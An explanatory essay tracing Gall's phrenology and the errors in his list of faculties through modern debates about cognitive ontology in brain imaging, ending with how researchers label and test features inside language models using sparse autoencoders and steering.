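The gang of boys was a better place to start than the prisons, because the boys knew one another, led similar lives and included both thieves and non-thieves. To test the link, Gall needed only to write down which boys stole, have someone who did not know them feel their heads, and repeat this with other gangs. If the prominence has nothing to do with stealing, the pattern would probably have disappeared by the second or third gang. Instead he collected more anecdotes, including one about a man with a very large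 prominence who was jailed several times for theft and finally decided to become a tailor so that he could steal without being punished.

Gall's followers went even further in explaining away contrary evidence. According to the W. W. Norton textbook, when a cast of the right side of Napoleon's skull did not fit his known character, one phrenologist replied that the left side of his brain, for which there was no cast, had been dominant. When Descartes's skull proved deficient in the regions for reason and reflection, some phrenologists answered that people had always overrated his rationality.

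If Gall had counted honestly, hardly any of his associations would have survived, and he would have published very few false organs even with the same bad list and bad instrument. His testing therefore did more than the list or the skulls to produce the false claims. He got the idea that there might be an organ of vanity from his list and a possible location for it from the skulls, but neither could have looked like a finding without careless testing.

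However, counting honestly would not have given Gall anything to replace these claims. He would have learned that he had no evidence for an organ of property, but not whether to look for it elsewhere or stop looking.

### Gall's better and worse faculties

The table compares five of Gall's more promising faculties, and two of his less promising ones, with what later researchers found.

| Gall's faculty | Where he put the organ | Nearest later finding | Where the match fails |
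|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Cerebellum | Areas in the hypothalamus | The place is wrong |
| Words and language | Frontal lobes, behind the eyes | Several areas, usually on the left side | One faculty became several operations |
| Colours | Front of the brain | An area on the underside, towards the back | The place is wrong, and the faculty includes artistic talent |
| Places | Front of the brain | The hippocampus and nearby areas | The hippocampus also serves other kinds of memory |
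| Persons | Front of the brain | An area on the underside that responds to faces | Knowing a person involves more than the face |
| Property | Temple | No single area | The behaviours have little in common |
| Benevolence | Top of the forehead | No single area | The name describes a trait |

The reproductive instinct is the clearest evidence that not all of Gall's errors came from his list. He was right to treat mating as a distinct function, and damage to a small area at the front of the hypothalamus can stop male rats from mating. His claim was false because he placed the instinct in the cerebellum. If he had placed it in the hypothalamus, much of his claim would have been true, but not all of it. Rats with this damage may still make an effort to reach a female, so wanting a mate and mating with her are partly separate operations.

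Besides the evidence of bulging eyes, Gall had several cases in which people lost language after damage to the frontal lobe, as *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* notes. He was right about the lobe but wrong about the place within it, since Broca's area lies well behind and to the side of the eyes. He also thought that every organ has a twin in the other hemisphere. The physician Marc Dax, however, collected more than eighty cases of people who had lost their memory for words, and concluded that doctors should always look for the damage in the left hemisphere. His son published the work in 1865.

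Broca's patients could no longer articulate words, which is a different problem from being bad at learning verse by heart. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described people with damage further back in the brain who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood little of what they heard. He explained language as the interaction of simpler sensory, motor and associative processes. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* credits him with effectively ending the search for higher faculties in particular parts of the brain. Gall's faculty was good enough to start a line of research, but researchers eventually abandoned it.

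Gall identified roughly the right kind of function for colour but placed it at the wrong end of the brain. People with damage to the colour area on the underside of the brain may see only shades of grey. However, Gall's faculty also included delight in colours and a painter's skill with them, both of which many people with perfect colour vision lack.

The evidence on places is the most favorable to Gall. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites a study in which London taxi drivers had larger posterior hippocampi than other people, and takes it as partial support for his idea that structure and function go together. The study also links the size of a brain part to knowledge of places, as Gall did. However, the drivers spend years learning the streets, so the difference may come from practice rather than an inborn gift. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides also have great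 difficulty forming new memories of any event, whether or not it concerns places. This makes the hippocampus look more like an organ of general memory, a faculty Gall had rejected.

The specialised operation for recognising people is narrower than Gall's faculty. After damage to the area that responds to faces, some people cannot recognise their own relatives by sight but can still recognise them by voice. Researchers also disagree about whether this area is specifically for faces or for telling apart any similar things a person knows well, such as birds or cars.

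Apart from reproduction, the better faculties on Gall's list are those limited to one kind of material, such as words, colours or routes. Pride is not limited in this way, since a person can be proud of a garden, a surname or refusing a bribe.

Some of Gall's successes may be luck. He had 27 faculties, and later researchers have reported thousands of results, so anyone looking for matches will find a few. In 1998, electrical stimulation near the place phrenologists assigned to mirth made a patient laugh. Parker Jones and colleagues think this was more likely than not a coincidence. Gall's ideas about language are a stronger case, because they influenced the people who made the discovery.

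### Size, and one organ for each faculty

Gall's belief that a bigger organ is a stronger one had some basis. The W. W. Norton textbook credits him with showing that animals with larger brains tend to behave in more flexible and intelligent ways. He went too far in applying this to the parts of the brain within a single species, because a pattern that holds across species need not hold among individuals. But this is a mistake of measurement, and later researchers could replace size with other measures, such as electrical activity or blood flow, without changing his list of faculties.

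Gall's assumption that each faculty has one organ is a more serious alternative to the list as his chief failure. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* calls organology a strong form of localisationism. If Gall had let a faculty depend on many parts of the brain together, he could have kept benevolence as the name of a trait. One could therefore argue that his list was acceptable and the one-organ assumption was the real mistake.

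The rule would have caused trouble with other lists of faculties too. Mental imagery belongs to the older faculty of imagination, not to any of Gall's faculties. W. W. Norton's *Recent Developments* reports that the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn studied it with brain imaging and found activity in several regions that handle different aspects of forming an image. So a researcher looking for a single organ of imagination would also have gone wrong.

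Gall was wrong to combine his list of faculties with the rule that each faculty has its own organ. The two are incompatible, so either the rule or most of the list has to go. Giving up the rule would have left him with much less, a psychology of character without organs, which catalogued how people differ and claimed only that the brain is somehow responsible. If he had changed the list instead, he could have kept looking for the functions of particular parts of the brain, as Wernicke later did. If we judge organology as a theory of organs, it is therefore reasonable to blame the list more than the rule, although one part of the brain may turn out to serve several entries on a new list.

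Dividing the mind into more specific functions was one of Gall's achievements, even though he divided it badly. At about the same time, the anatomist Soemmerring was still looking for a single organ of the soul, and proposed the fluid in the brain's cavities. *Faculties and Modularity* (Hufendiek and Wild, 2015) describes Soemmerring's book as the end of an old tradition and Gall's work as the beginning of a new one, and calls Gall the grandfather of the functional decomposition of the mind. He deserves that credit for the attempt, which doesn't excuse the faults in his list.

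### How Young and a modern textbook apportion the blame

Young calls cranioscopy the "undoing" of Gall's psychological and physiological work. As Gall and his followers became less critical about bumps, scientists paid less attention to his detailed findings. Young adds in a note to his paper on Gall and Ferrier that scientific physiology and psychology separated from head-reading over whether this method was legitimate. *The birth of localization theory* (2010), chapter 10 of a handbook of neurology, gives a similar history, in which organology, with its emphasis on bumps, fell into disrepute. The idea of localization then recovered through clinical cases of lost speech and Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig's 1870 experiments on movement in animals.

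This is good evidence about what Gall's contemporaries noticed. They had other complaints, such as materialism and his habit of lecturing for money, and Flourens did attack the faculties. But Young points out that Flourens, François Magendie and Johannes Müller, the leading experimenters of the next generation, made no attempt to find out by observation what the functions of the brain are. They went back to categories such as memory, reason and will. If Gall's list had been the fault that mattered most to them, they would hardly have replaced it with the one he had been trying to improve.

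Young criticizes more than Gall's cranioscopy. He finds the faculties circular, and he says that Gall looked for confirmations and did not take exceptions seriously enough. He doesn't say whether these faults were worse than cranioscopy, and "undoing" describes what happened to Gall's reputation more than what was wrong with his theory.

The W. W. Norton textbook ranks Gall's errors. It treats inferring the brain's shape from the skull as a mistake that ruined the practice of reading heads but left open whether the brain's shape is related to character. It calls the choice of faculties a "more fundamental" weakness, because they are complex qualities that result from many interacting factors. But it calls only the unreliable testing "fatal." This ranking makes sense because better instruments would not have corrected the list of faculties, and the unreliable testing allowed false claims to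 be accepted.

Bouillaud and Broca had no adequate classification of psychological characteristics, but they made progress with one rough category from Gall's list because they checked it against damaged brains. Researchers can improve a poor list by using evidence to divide its entries. The textbook therefore goes too far when it says that attempts to localize psychological characteristics were doomed as long as phrenology lacked an adequate classification of them.

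The argument in steps therefore supports a narrower thesis than the one it was meant to prove. Seventeen or so of Gall's 27 faculties probably had no organ of the kind he described, so no instrument could have found one, and a good instrument might have made it harder to see why. In that sense the list was his deepest mistake, but other mistakes turned his contemporaries against him and did more to convince him that his organs were real. The list also doesn't explain why he put the reproductive instinct in the cerebellum.

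## Mental categories in brain imaging since phrenology

Gall had to judge the living brain from the outside of the head, but modern researchers can look inside it with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer, or with functional magnetic resonance imaging. Both methods are slow and rather coarse, though far better than feeling the skull for bumps. Researchers still have to choose which mental functions to look for, and most have taken their list from psychology.

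A cognitive ontology is the set of mental kinds that a science of mind and brain assumes exist and tries to map. Burnston, in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, asks whether everyday categories such as perception, emotion, memory and attention correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain. Three of these four are old general faculties that Gall tried to replace. Viola, in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, traces back to phrenology the assumption that each mental entity corresponds to exactly one entity in the brain.

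### Reverse inference

In most imaging experiments, researchers choose a mental process, such as feeling compassion, and look for the regions that become active during it. In a reverse inference, they infer the mental process from activity in a region. Even if a region is nearly always active when people feel compassion, its activity does not prove that a person is feeling compassion, because other mental processes may also activate it.

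How much we can infer from the activity depends on how often the region is active when people are doing something else. The table gives invented numbers for a thousand imaging experiments, fifty of which made people feel compassion.

| | Region active | Region not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Anything else | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 325 | 675 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of compassion (C) once we know that the region is active (A). The vertical bar means "given":

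P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / [P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)]

With these numbers, the probability that the experiment involved compassion is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 12 per cent. In the table, this is 40 of the 325 experiments with an active region. The activity raises the probability from 5 per cent to 12, but the experiment was still probably about something else.

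Suppose a second region is active in 20 of the 50 compassion experiments but only 19 of the other 950. If this region is active, the probability of compassion is 20/39, or about 51 per cent. It responds to compassion half as often as the first region, but its activity is much better evidence of compassion because it seldom responds to anything else.

The starting probability matters too. If an experimenter has shown people photographs of crying children and already thinks they are as likely as not to feel compassion, activity in the first region raises that probability from 50 to about 73 per cent. A reverse inference can therefore be reasonable when there are other grounds for it.

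In 2011, the marketing writer Martin Lindstrom argued in the *New York Times* that people love their iPhones. Part of his evidence was activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, which he linked to love and compassion. Poldrack replied in a letter, also signed by 44 other neuroscientists, that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, about the same proportion as the first region in the table. He added that in studies of decision making, it is associated with negative emotions more often than positive ones.

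Bayes' rule can correct the inference, but not the categories. To fill in the table, somebody had to sort a thousand experiments by whether they involved compassion. If "compassion" covers several different processes, the 12 per cent is only the probability that an experimenter would have used that word. The same calculation would work for benevolence or any other faculty on Gall's list. If a region were active in most experiments on kindness and in few others, its activity would be a useful sign of kindness, but we would still not know what the region does.

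### Blaming localization or blaming the categories

The psychologist William Uttal made the comparison with Gall in the title of his 2001 book, *The New Phrenology*. Bechtel counts him among the critics who stress how much the results of localization studies vary. Most researchers treat this variation as noise, but the critics take it as a sign that the brain does not divide its work among regions at all. If they are right, even a better list of mental functions could not be matched to brain regions.

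Bechtel accepts some of the evidence behind this view. In the visual system, for example, as many connections run backwards through the supposed stages of processing as run forwards. But he points out that a network can combine specialised parts with extensive communication between them. In a small-world network, most connections are local and a few are long-range. The local clusters can specialise, while the long-range connections let activity elsewhere change what they do. A brain organised this way has neither Gall's independent organs nor the undivided hemispheres that Flourens described.

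In *Functional ontologies for cognition* (2005), Cathy Price and Karl Friston blamed the categories and called for descriptions of function that fit the regions of the brain. Suppose one region is active when people pity a stranger, taste sour milk and lose a bet. An experimenter using traditional categories would report three functions. One who followed Price and Friston would look for a single operation that all three situations require, such as registering a change in the state of the body. The risk is choosing a description so broad that it explains none of the tasks, such as "processing information", which would fit every region of the brain.

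Michael Anderson argued in *After Phrenology* (2014) that the brain reuses the same regions for many tasks. On this view, abilities differ mainly in which regions work together, much as words differ in how they combine the same letters. Kindness could then depend on the brain without having a region of its own. The regions active during kind acts might be similar to those active during haggling, and the difference would lie in how the regions influenced one another.

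Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2018) suggest that brain regions seem to have many functions partly because of the categories researchers use, and that better categories might reduce the problem. In the same way, a washing machine's motor runs during the wash, the rinse and the spin, so someone who recognised only those three functions would conclude that the motor has three, though it only turns the drum. Viola describes two ways of giving up the one-to-one assumption. Researchers can accept that mental functions and brain regions correspond many to many, or they can change the list of things to be matched.

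Ylikoski defends localization as a fallible shortcut that can lead researchers to correct their categories. He agrees with the critics that many imaging studies draw hasty conclusions from thin evidence, but he thinks rejecting the whole project for that reason is a misunderstanding. Scientists first use common sense and older theories to define the phenomenon they want to explain, and if they repeatedly fail to localize it, they may have to define it differently. "The visual system" could be an example. Ylikoski cites a suggestion that it is a collection of separate systems, most of which guide quick movements and contribute nothing to the conscious picture of a scene.

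This defence needs some limit, because Gall's followers also promised better charts. Ylikoski says that researchers should worry if attempts at mechanistic explanation keep failing, but he does not say how many failures would be enough. A fairer test is whether each new set of categories leads to predictions that the old one did not. A researcher who split benevolence into noticing distress and acting to relieve it could predict that some brain injuries would damage one and spare the other. If no such injury were ever found, that would count against the split.

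### Categories drawn from published scans

Another approach is to derive the categories from the imaging results themselves. Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering relations between mind, brain, and mental disorders using topic mapping*, tried this by applying data mining to a large database of results. In 2021 Beam, Potts and colleagues, in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, went further, with 18,155 articles that reported 605,292 locations of brain activity. They assigned the locations to 118 brain structures and searched the articles for 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks. Their procedure had four main steps:

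1. They counted how often each term and each structure occurred in the same article, and compared this with the number they would expect if the two were unrelated.
2. They grouped structures that went with similar terms into circuits. They did this separately for every number of circuits from 2 to 50.
3. They gave each circuit between 5 and 25 terms, choosing the number that made the terms and structures predict each other best.
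4. They named each circuit after whichever of its terms occurred most centrally among the others.

Beam and colleagues use the word "domain" for a circuit together with its terms. They used 70 per cent of the articles to build the domains, 20 per cent to adjust the method and 10 per cent to test it.

Beam and colleagues used the version with six domains for most of their comparisons: memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022), a news article about the study, points out that none of the six is about emotion. The researchers found the emotional terms scattered across other domains. The "memory" circuit, for example, included the amygdala and had terms for both emotion and memory. They see this as support for the theory that people construct emotions from more general processes.

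However, whether emotion has its own domain depends on how many domains there are. In the version with eight, the memory domain divides into one for memory, centred on the hippocampus, and one for emotion, centred on the amygdala. In the version with 22, memory divides further, into recall and encoding among others. Beam and colleagues say that the best number depends on the purpose. Their study therefore does not show that the brain has six basic functions, or that emotion is not one of them.

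They also compared their six domains with two lists by experts. One was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a scheme from the US National Institute of Mental Health that includes separate domains for positive and negative emotion. The other was the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), which classifies mental disorders by their symptoms. In articles kept back for testing, the new domains linked words to brain structures more reliably than either list. For the DSM's psychotic disorders, brain locations predicted the words in an article no better than chance.

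The advantage over RDoC was small. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the domains Beam and colleagues built scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than RDoC at predicting structures from words. The new domains also sorted the articles into more distinct groups, but the researchers report no gain over RDoC in how well the domains described single articles. Some advantage was to be expected, because they had built their domains to fit this literature, while the experts behind RDoC also had other aims.

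The new categories also depend partly on existing psychology. When Beam and colleagues repeated the analysis with the words alone, the result was closer to RDoC and the DSM, so the brain locations did make a difference. But the method could only regroup terms that psychologists already used, so it could not name an operation that nobody had thought of. It also put each structure in only one circuit, which rules out reuse from the start. Beam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention the insula and the anterior cingulate, which are active in a wide range of tasks.

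If no domain of benevolence appeared in any version, from 2 circuits to 50, this would suggest that the words researchers use for kindness do not correspond to a distinctive set of brain structures, at least at the resolution of a scanner. Kind people would still differ from unkind ones. If a domain of benevolence did appear, it would reliably link a group of words to a group of structures, but the link might exist only because most studies of kindness used the same few tasks.

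In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues tested RDoC on whole-brain maps instead of on words and reported locations. The 84 maps came from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. Their statistical model allowed for one factor common to all the tasks as well as several specific ones. The common factor is a sensible precaution because almost every task in a scanner requires people to stay alert and follow instructions, and the resulting brain activity could make unrelated abilities look alike. Their model divides RDoC's single domain of cognitive systems into several.

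### Self-regulation in tasks and questionnaires

A brain map is also misleading if the task does not measure what its name suggests. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) examined this problem without brain imaging in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*. Self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals, is a modern concept similar to Gall's firmness of purpose. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about how impulsive or persistent people are, and with tasks. In a stop-signal task, for instance, people press a key as quickly as they can but must hold back if a signal appears.

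Eisenberg and colleagues recruited 522 people online and gave them 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires. They included measures of other things, such as personality and working memory, to find the limits of self-regulation. They calculated 193 scores for each person, and 150 of the participants later took the whole set again. Scores on the tasks were almost unrelated to scores on the questionnaires, although people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other if both measure the same ability.

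Eisenberg and colleagues therefore analysed the questionnaires and tasks separately. They used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions that account for the correlations among many scores. They found 12 dimensions for the questionnaires and 5 for the tasks. The time people took to stop an action fell on the same dimension as the time they took to perceive a stimulus and move a finger. Eisenberg and colleagues argue that if they had used only stopping tasks, they would probably have found a separate dimension and called it response inhibition.

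They then tried to predict eight self-reported outcomes, including drinking, smoking, obesity, mental health and income. The questionnaires explained an average of 10 per cent of the differences between people, ranging from 3 to 29 per cent. The tasks explained 1 per cent on average and never more than 6. Single task scores were often unreliable, but this does not explain the result, because the combined scores were stable from one session to the next and still predicted very little.

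One explanation for the questionnaires' better result is that both they and the outcomes relied on what people said about themselves. A man who knows he drinks heavily may describe himself as impulsive for that reason, and his answer then "predicts" his drinking. Different outcomes also depended on different dimensions. Emotional control predicted only mental health, while social risk-taking was related to several outcomes.

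Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that self-regulation is not a coherent single construct, though they make some allowance for a narrower idea of self-control because the questionnaires on impulsivity and long-term goals did group together. Their evidence concerns differences between people, so it counts more strongly against a single trait of self-regulation than against a shared mechanism. If everyone used the same stopping operation about equally well, it would explain few differences in drinking or income, but it could still help each person resist a drink. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data* (Bissett, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2024) has since provided brain scans for evaluating the same construct.

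A similar study of benevolence might combine questionnaires about kindness, a task in which people divide money with a stranger, and a record of how often they help their neighbours. If the three measures were unrelated, benevolence would not be a single trait, and there would be little point in looking for its organ. Close agreement between them would show that Gall was right that some people are generally kinder than others, but not that kindness has an organ.

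### Whether language and memory are one domain or two

Gall listed the memory of words and the sense of language as separate faculties, and Spurzheim merged them. Researchers still disagree about a similar question. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) discusses whether finding a word and recalling an event belong to one domain of the mind or two.

In one study, three people with severe amnesia, whose hippocampus was damaged on both sides, named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did, although none of the three had an obvious language disorder. Conversely, people with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that first affects language, do worse than healthy people on memory tests, even when the tests use pictures or objects instead of words. These results suggest that memory and language are connected. But some patients have lost the ability to recall events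 and kept the ability to find words, and others the reverse, which suggests that these two abilities are independent.

Brain imaging does not settle whether language and memory are one domain or two. In one analysis of the literature, their maps had a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This partial overlap could be used to support either view. Even complete overlap might not show that they are one domain, because the same region could be doing different things for language and for memory. Piai and colleagues conclude that more data will not answer the question unless researchers also say in advance what kind of relation they are looking for.

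### The cycle of kinds

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, explain why the brain alone cannot settle such disputes. They start with how to decide what a task measures. In the Simon task, people sometimes have to press a left-hand button when something appears on the right, which slows them down. Psychologists often say that it and the stop-signal task both measure response inhibition, but the Simon task might instead measure how people choose between two responses.

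One way to decide is to check whether the two tasks use the same brain mechanism, but this raises two more problems, which Francken and colleagues illustrate with magnets. A lodestone and an electromagnet both attract iron because of how their electrons line up, but the alignment has different causes. Whether they contain the same mechanism depends on how much detail we include. We also have to decide whether the electromagnet's power supply is part of the magnet or only a condition for its working. Similarly, no two brains are identical, so researchers must decide which differences matter and where a mechanism ends.

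What matters depends on the ability researchers want to explain. They therefore use mechanisms to decide which abilities are the same, and abilities to decide which mechanisms are the same. Francken and colleagues call this the cycle of kinds. The later paper *How to build a cognitive ontology* names this cycle and the many-to-many relation between mind and brain as the two main obstacles to using neuroscience to list mental kinds.

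Francken and colleagues do not think the circle is hopeless. Scientists who studied heat began with the feeling of hotness, built instruments to measure what they thought caused it, and then used those instruments to correct their first ideas. Researchers on the mind can also repeatedly revise their tasks, categories and account of the brain until they fit together. Each round can improve on the last, although the resulting list of categories may not be the only one that would fit.

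For this reason Francken and colleagues accept pluralism about mental kinds. No level of detail is right for every purpose, so different lists of mental kinds can be legitimate for different uses, provided that each respects real causal differences. They give the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the questioner. Anyone explaining how people do arithmetic has to put the horse in a different category, however many correct answers it gives.

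Everyday categories may therefore be useful even where they do not match the organisation of the brain. In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst thinks a neat match is unlikely and considers whether we should replace everyday categories. Pluralism gives a reason to keep them, at least for many purposes. Someone choosing a guardian for a child needs to know whether a person is reliably kind, but may not need to know whether the kindness comes from distress at other people's suffering or from a strong sense of duty. A doctor treating a patient who has become callous after a brain injury does need to know, because the two kinds of kindness could break down in different ways.

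Pluralism also makes the objection to Gall's list more precise. He wanted one list both to describe character and to divide up the brain, but a pluralist can accept benevolence as a description of character without accepting it as a division of the brain.

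## What a label on a network feature claims

Researchers who study artificial neural networks also attach everyday words to patterns of internal activity. Unlike brain scientists, they can record every number inside a network, change any of them and run the same text again. But they still have to decide which patterns to treat as units and what to call them.

### A language model's activity as a vector

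A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. The network processes each token in a series of layers, and between two layers its activity at that token is a list of numbers, called a vector. In Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. They fix a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, as two numbers fix a point on a map.

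Researchers first hoped to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now more often look for features, which are directions in the space and can involve many of the numbers. If the activity at words about coffee lies further along a direction than the activity at other words, that direction is a candidate for a coffee feature. The space has room for far more than 3,584 such directions if they can overlap slightly and only a few are active at a time.

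Researchers can also change the activity along a direction. If x is the activity and d the direction, steering replaces x with

x + c × d

where c is positive to add the feature and negative to take it away. They then compare what the model writes with and without the change.

### Two ways to reach a labelled feature

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can break a network into components and then ask what each one does, or they can start with a concept and look for a component that corresponds to it.

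Those who start with components often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds the vector x as a sum of a few features from a large set. Its first half, the encoder, calculates a strength f for each feature. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The strengths are never negative, and for any one token most of them are zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its two main terms:

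loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second is a penalty for using many features, and a common choice for S(f) is the sum of the features' strengths. λ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activity almost perfectly using features that mean nothing in particular, but if the penalty is too large, it uses very few features and loses information.

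Training an autoencoder doesn't specify what its features should represent, so it produces numbered directions without labels. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with 16,384 of these features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. That is too many for people to read through, so a second language model usually writes the labels. It receives texts in which a feature is active and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. Researchers score the phrase by testing how well a model can use it to predict where else the feature will be active.

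Human vocabulary enters this procedure late, when the second model describes a pattern in words. It produces a phrase for every feature, including those that no human phrase fits. The second model usually sees only the texts that activate a feature, so the label doesn't describe how the feature affects what the first model writes.

In the other approach, the word comes first. A researcher who wants a vector for fear can collect texts that express fear, average the model's activity over them, and subtract the average over comparison texts:

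v = average of x over fearful texts − average of x over comparison texts

Researchers have made vectors of this kind for emotion words. The method needs no autoencoder, and researchers choose the label before looking inside the network. It will produce a vector for any word, much as a brain scan will show some difference between any two tasks. Averaging over texts about weeds would produce a weed vector, though weeds have no structure in common. If most of the fearful texts describe events at night and the comparison texts do not, the vector for fear will also partly be a vector for darkness.

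Starting with components can reveal something nobody had a word for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. People might do such sums by carrying digits, but a search for the part of the network that does this would have failed, because the network had learned to use a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards.

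### Four claims in one label

Suppose that a feature has the label "coffee". The label can carry at least four claims:

1. The feature is active on texts about coffee.
2. It represents coffee, meaning that its activity carries information about coffee and not just about something that often accompanies it.
3. The model uses it, so that changing the feature changes what the model writes.
4. It performs the operation that the word names.

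The last claim arises for labels that name an operation, such as "addition", "planning" or "deceit", but not for "coffee", which names a topic. A feature labelled "deceit" might be active on stories about liars and help the model write them, yet play no part when the model deceives a user.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) why the later claims do not follow from the earlier ones. They distinguish between information that a researcher can read from a system's activity and information that later stages of the system use. For example, researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will sort the objects. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they do not need for the task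 they learned.

Some writers include use in their definition of "represent". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt Freiesleben's definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating the part changes the role that the concept plays in the output. This definition combines the second and third claims. This usage is reasonable, but readers of a label then need to know which definition its author used.

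Researchers test the third claim by removing or steering a feature. If the output changes, the feature has what Hu and colleagues call causal relevance, but the change does not reveal its causal role, which is what it contributes to the computation. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches. If researchers briefly silence a certain song area in a finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but finches with permanent damage to the same area recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits further along, so it exaggerates what the area does. In language models, removing a component can instead understate what it does, because later components sometimes make up for the missing one, to a degree that varies from text to text.

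Freiesleben uses addition as an example of a represented concept. On his definition, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. Such a unit might do the adding, but it might instead hold the first number until a later stage needs it, or only signal that the text calls for a sum. Removing the unit would stop the network from adding in all these cases. A smaller change could distinguish them. If the unit holds the first number, altering it slightly while the network works out 7 plus 5 might produce 13, the correct answer to 8 plus 5. If it only signals that a sum is due, the network might write something other than a sum. Hu and colleagues recommend experiments of this sort, in which researchers first state the operation and then work out which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

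### Coffee, coffins and steering

Ronge and colleagues tested labels and steering on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to see whether the impressive examples Anthropic had published for its own model would hold up elsewhere. They used 32 existing sparse autoencoders, one for each layer, with about 32,000 features each. Another language model had written the labels.

Some labels matched how their features behaved. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in English, and on the corresponding passages in German and Japanese. When researchers steered the model towards this feature, it completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Labels for more abstract things were accurate too. When a feature for regret and sadness was turned up, the model gave a melancholy ending to a sentence about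 the best thing that had ever happened to someone.

Other labels were wrong in ways their wording did not reveal. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". They also found a Morocco feature that responded to "morsel" and "morals". The coffee label's first claim is true, since the feature is active on texts about coffee, and so is its third, since the model uses the feature. Only the second is false. The error is in the label, because one that mentioned the letters would have been accurate.

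A label can also be true but nearly useless. One feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens. It was active on texts about climate change, but a researcher could infer almost nothing about a text's topic from that activity.

Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and coffee culture and another for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to them. If the labels marked real differences, each set should have activated its own feature most. Only two of the five sets did. The feature for drinks did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own. It responded after "cup of" and "drank", including when the drink was poison, so it may have responded more to drinking than to any particular drink.

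Steering gave mixed results. The table shows how the model continued four sentences, with the steering strength in brackets.

| Feature label | Start of the sentence | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | My favorite drink is | A margarita | Coffee (2) |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | A margarita | Coffee (5), hot tea (6 and 8) |
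| Tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | Baseball | Soccer (1), tennis (2) |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | Hummingbird | American robin (2, 5 and 10) |

The examples show only one continuation for each setting, and a language model's output is partly random, so the detour through soccer may be chance. The robin is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared at three strengths. The right strength varied from feature to feature. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and often had little effect in late ones.

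Ronge and colleagues chose these cases rather than sampling at random, so their examples do not show what share of labels is wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if anyone intends to rely on features for safety. This is a fair warning against trusting a label without testing it, but many labels may still be good.

### How often automated descriptions fail

Kim and colleagues come closer to estimating how many labels are good. They took the 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B and gave each one labels from three language models. They also collected twenty texts for each feature, including some that activated it only weakly. Three experts each spent about two hours comparing labels with texts, and each judged roughly a hundred features. A classifier trained on those judgments then sorted the rest.

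Between 45 and 51 per cent of the features had labels that described them well. The experts could attribute a failure to the describing model, which might have missed a shared word ending or topic, or to the feature itself, which might be active on texts with nothing in common. They attributed the great majority of failures to the feature. If this is right, better describing models would not help much, because most of the poorly labelled features had no pattern to describe.

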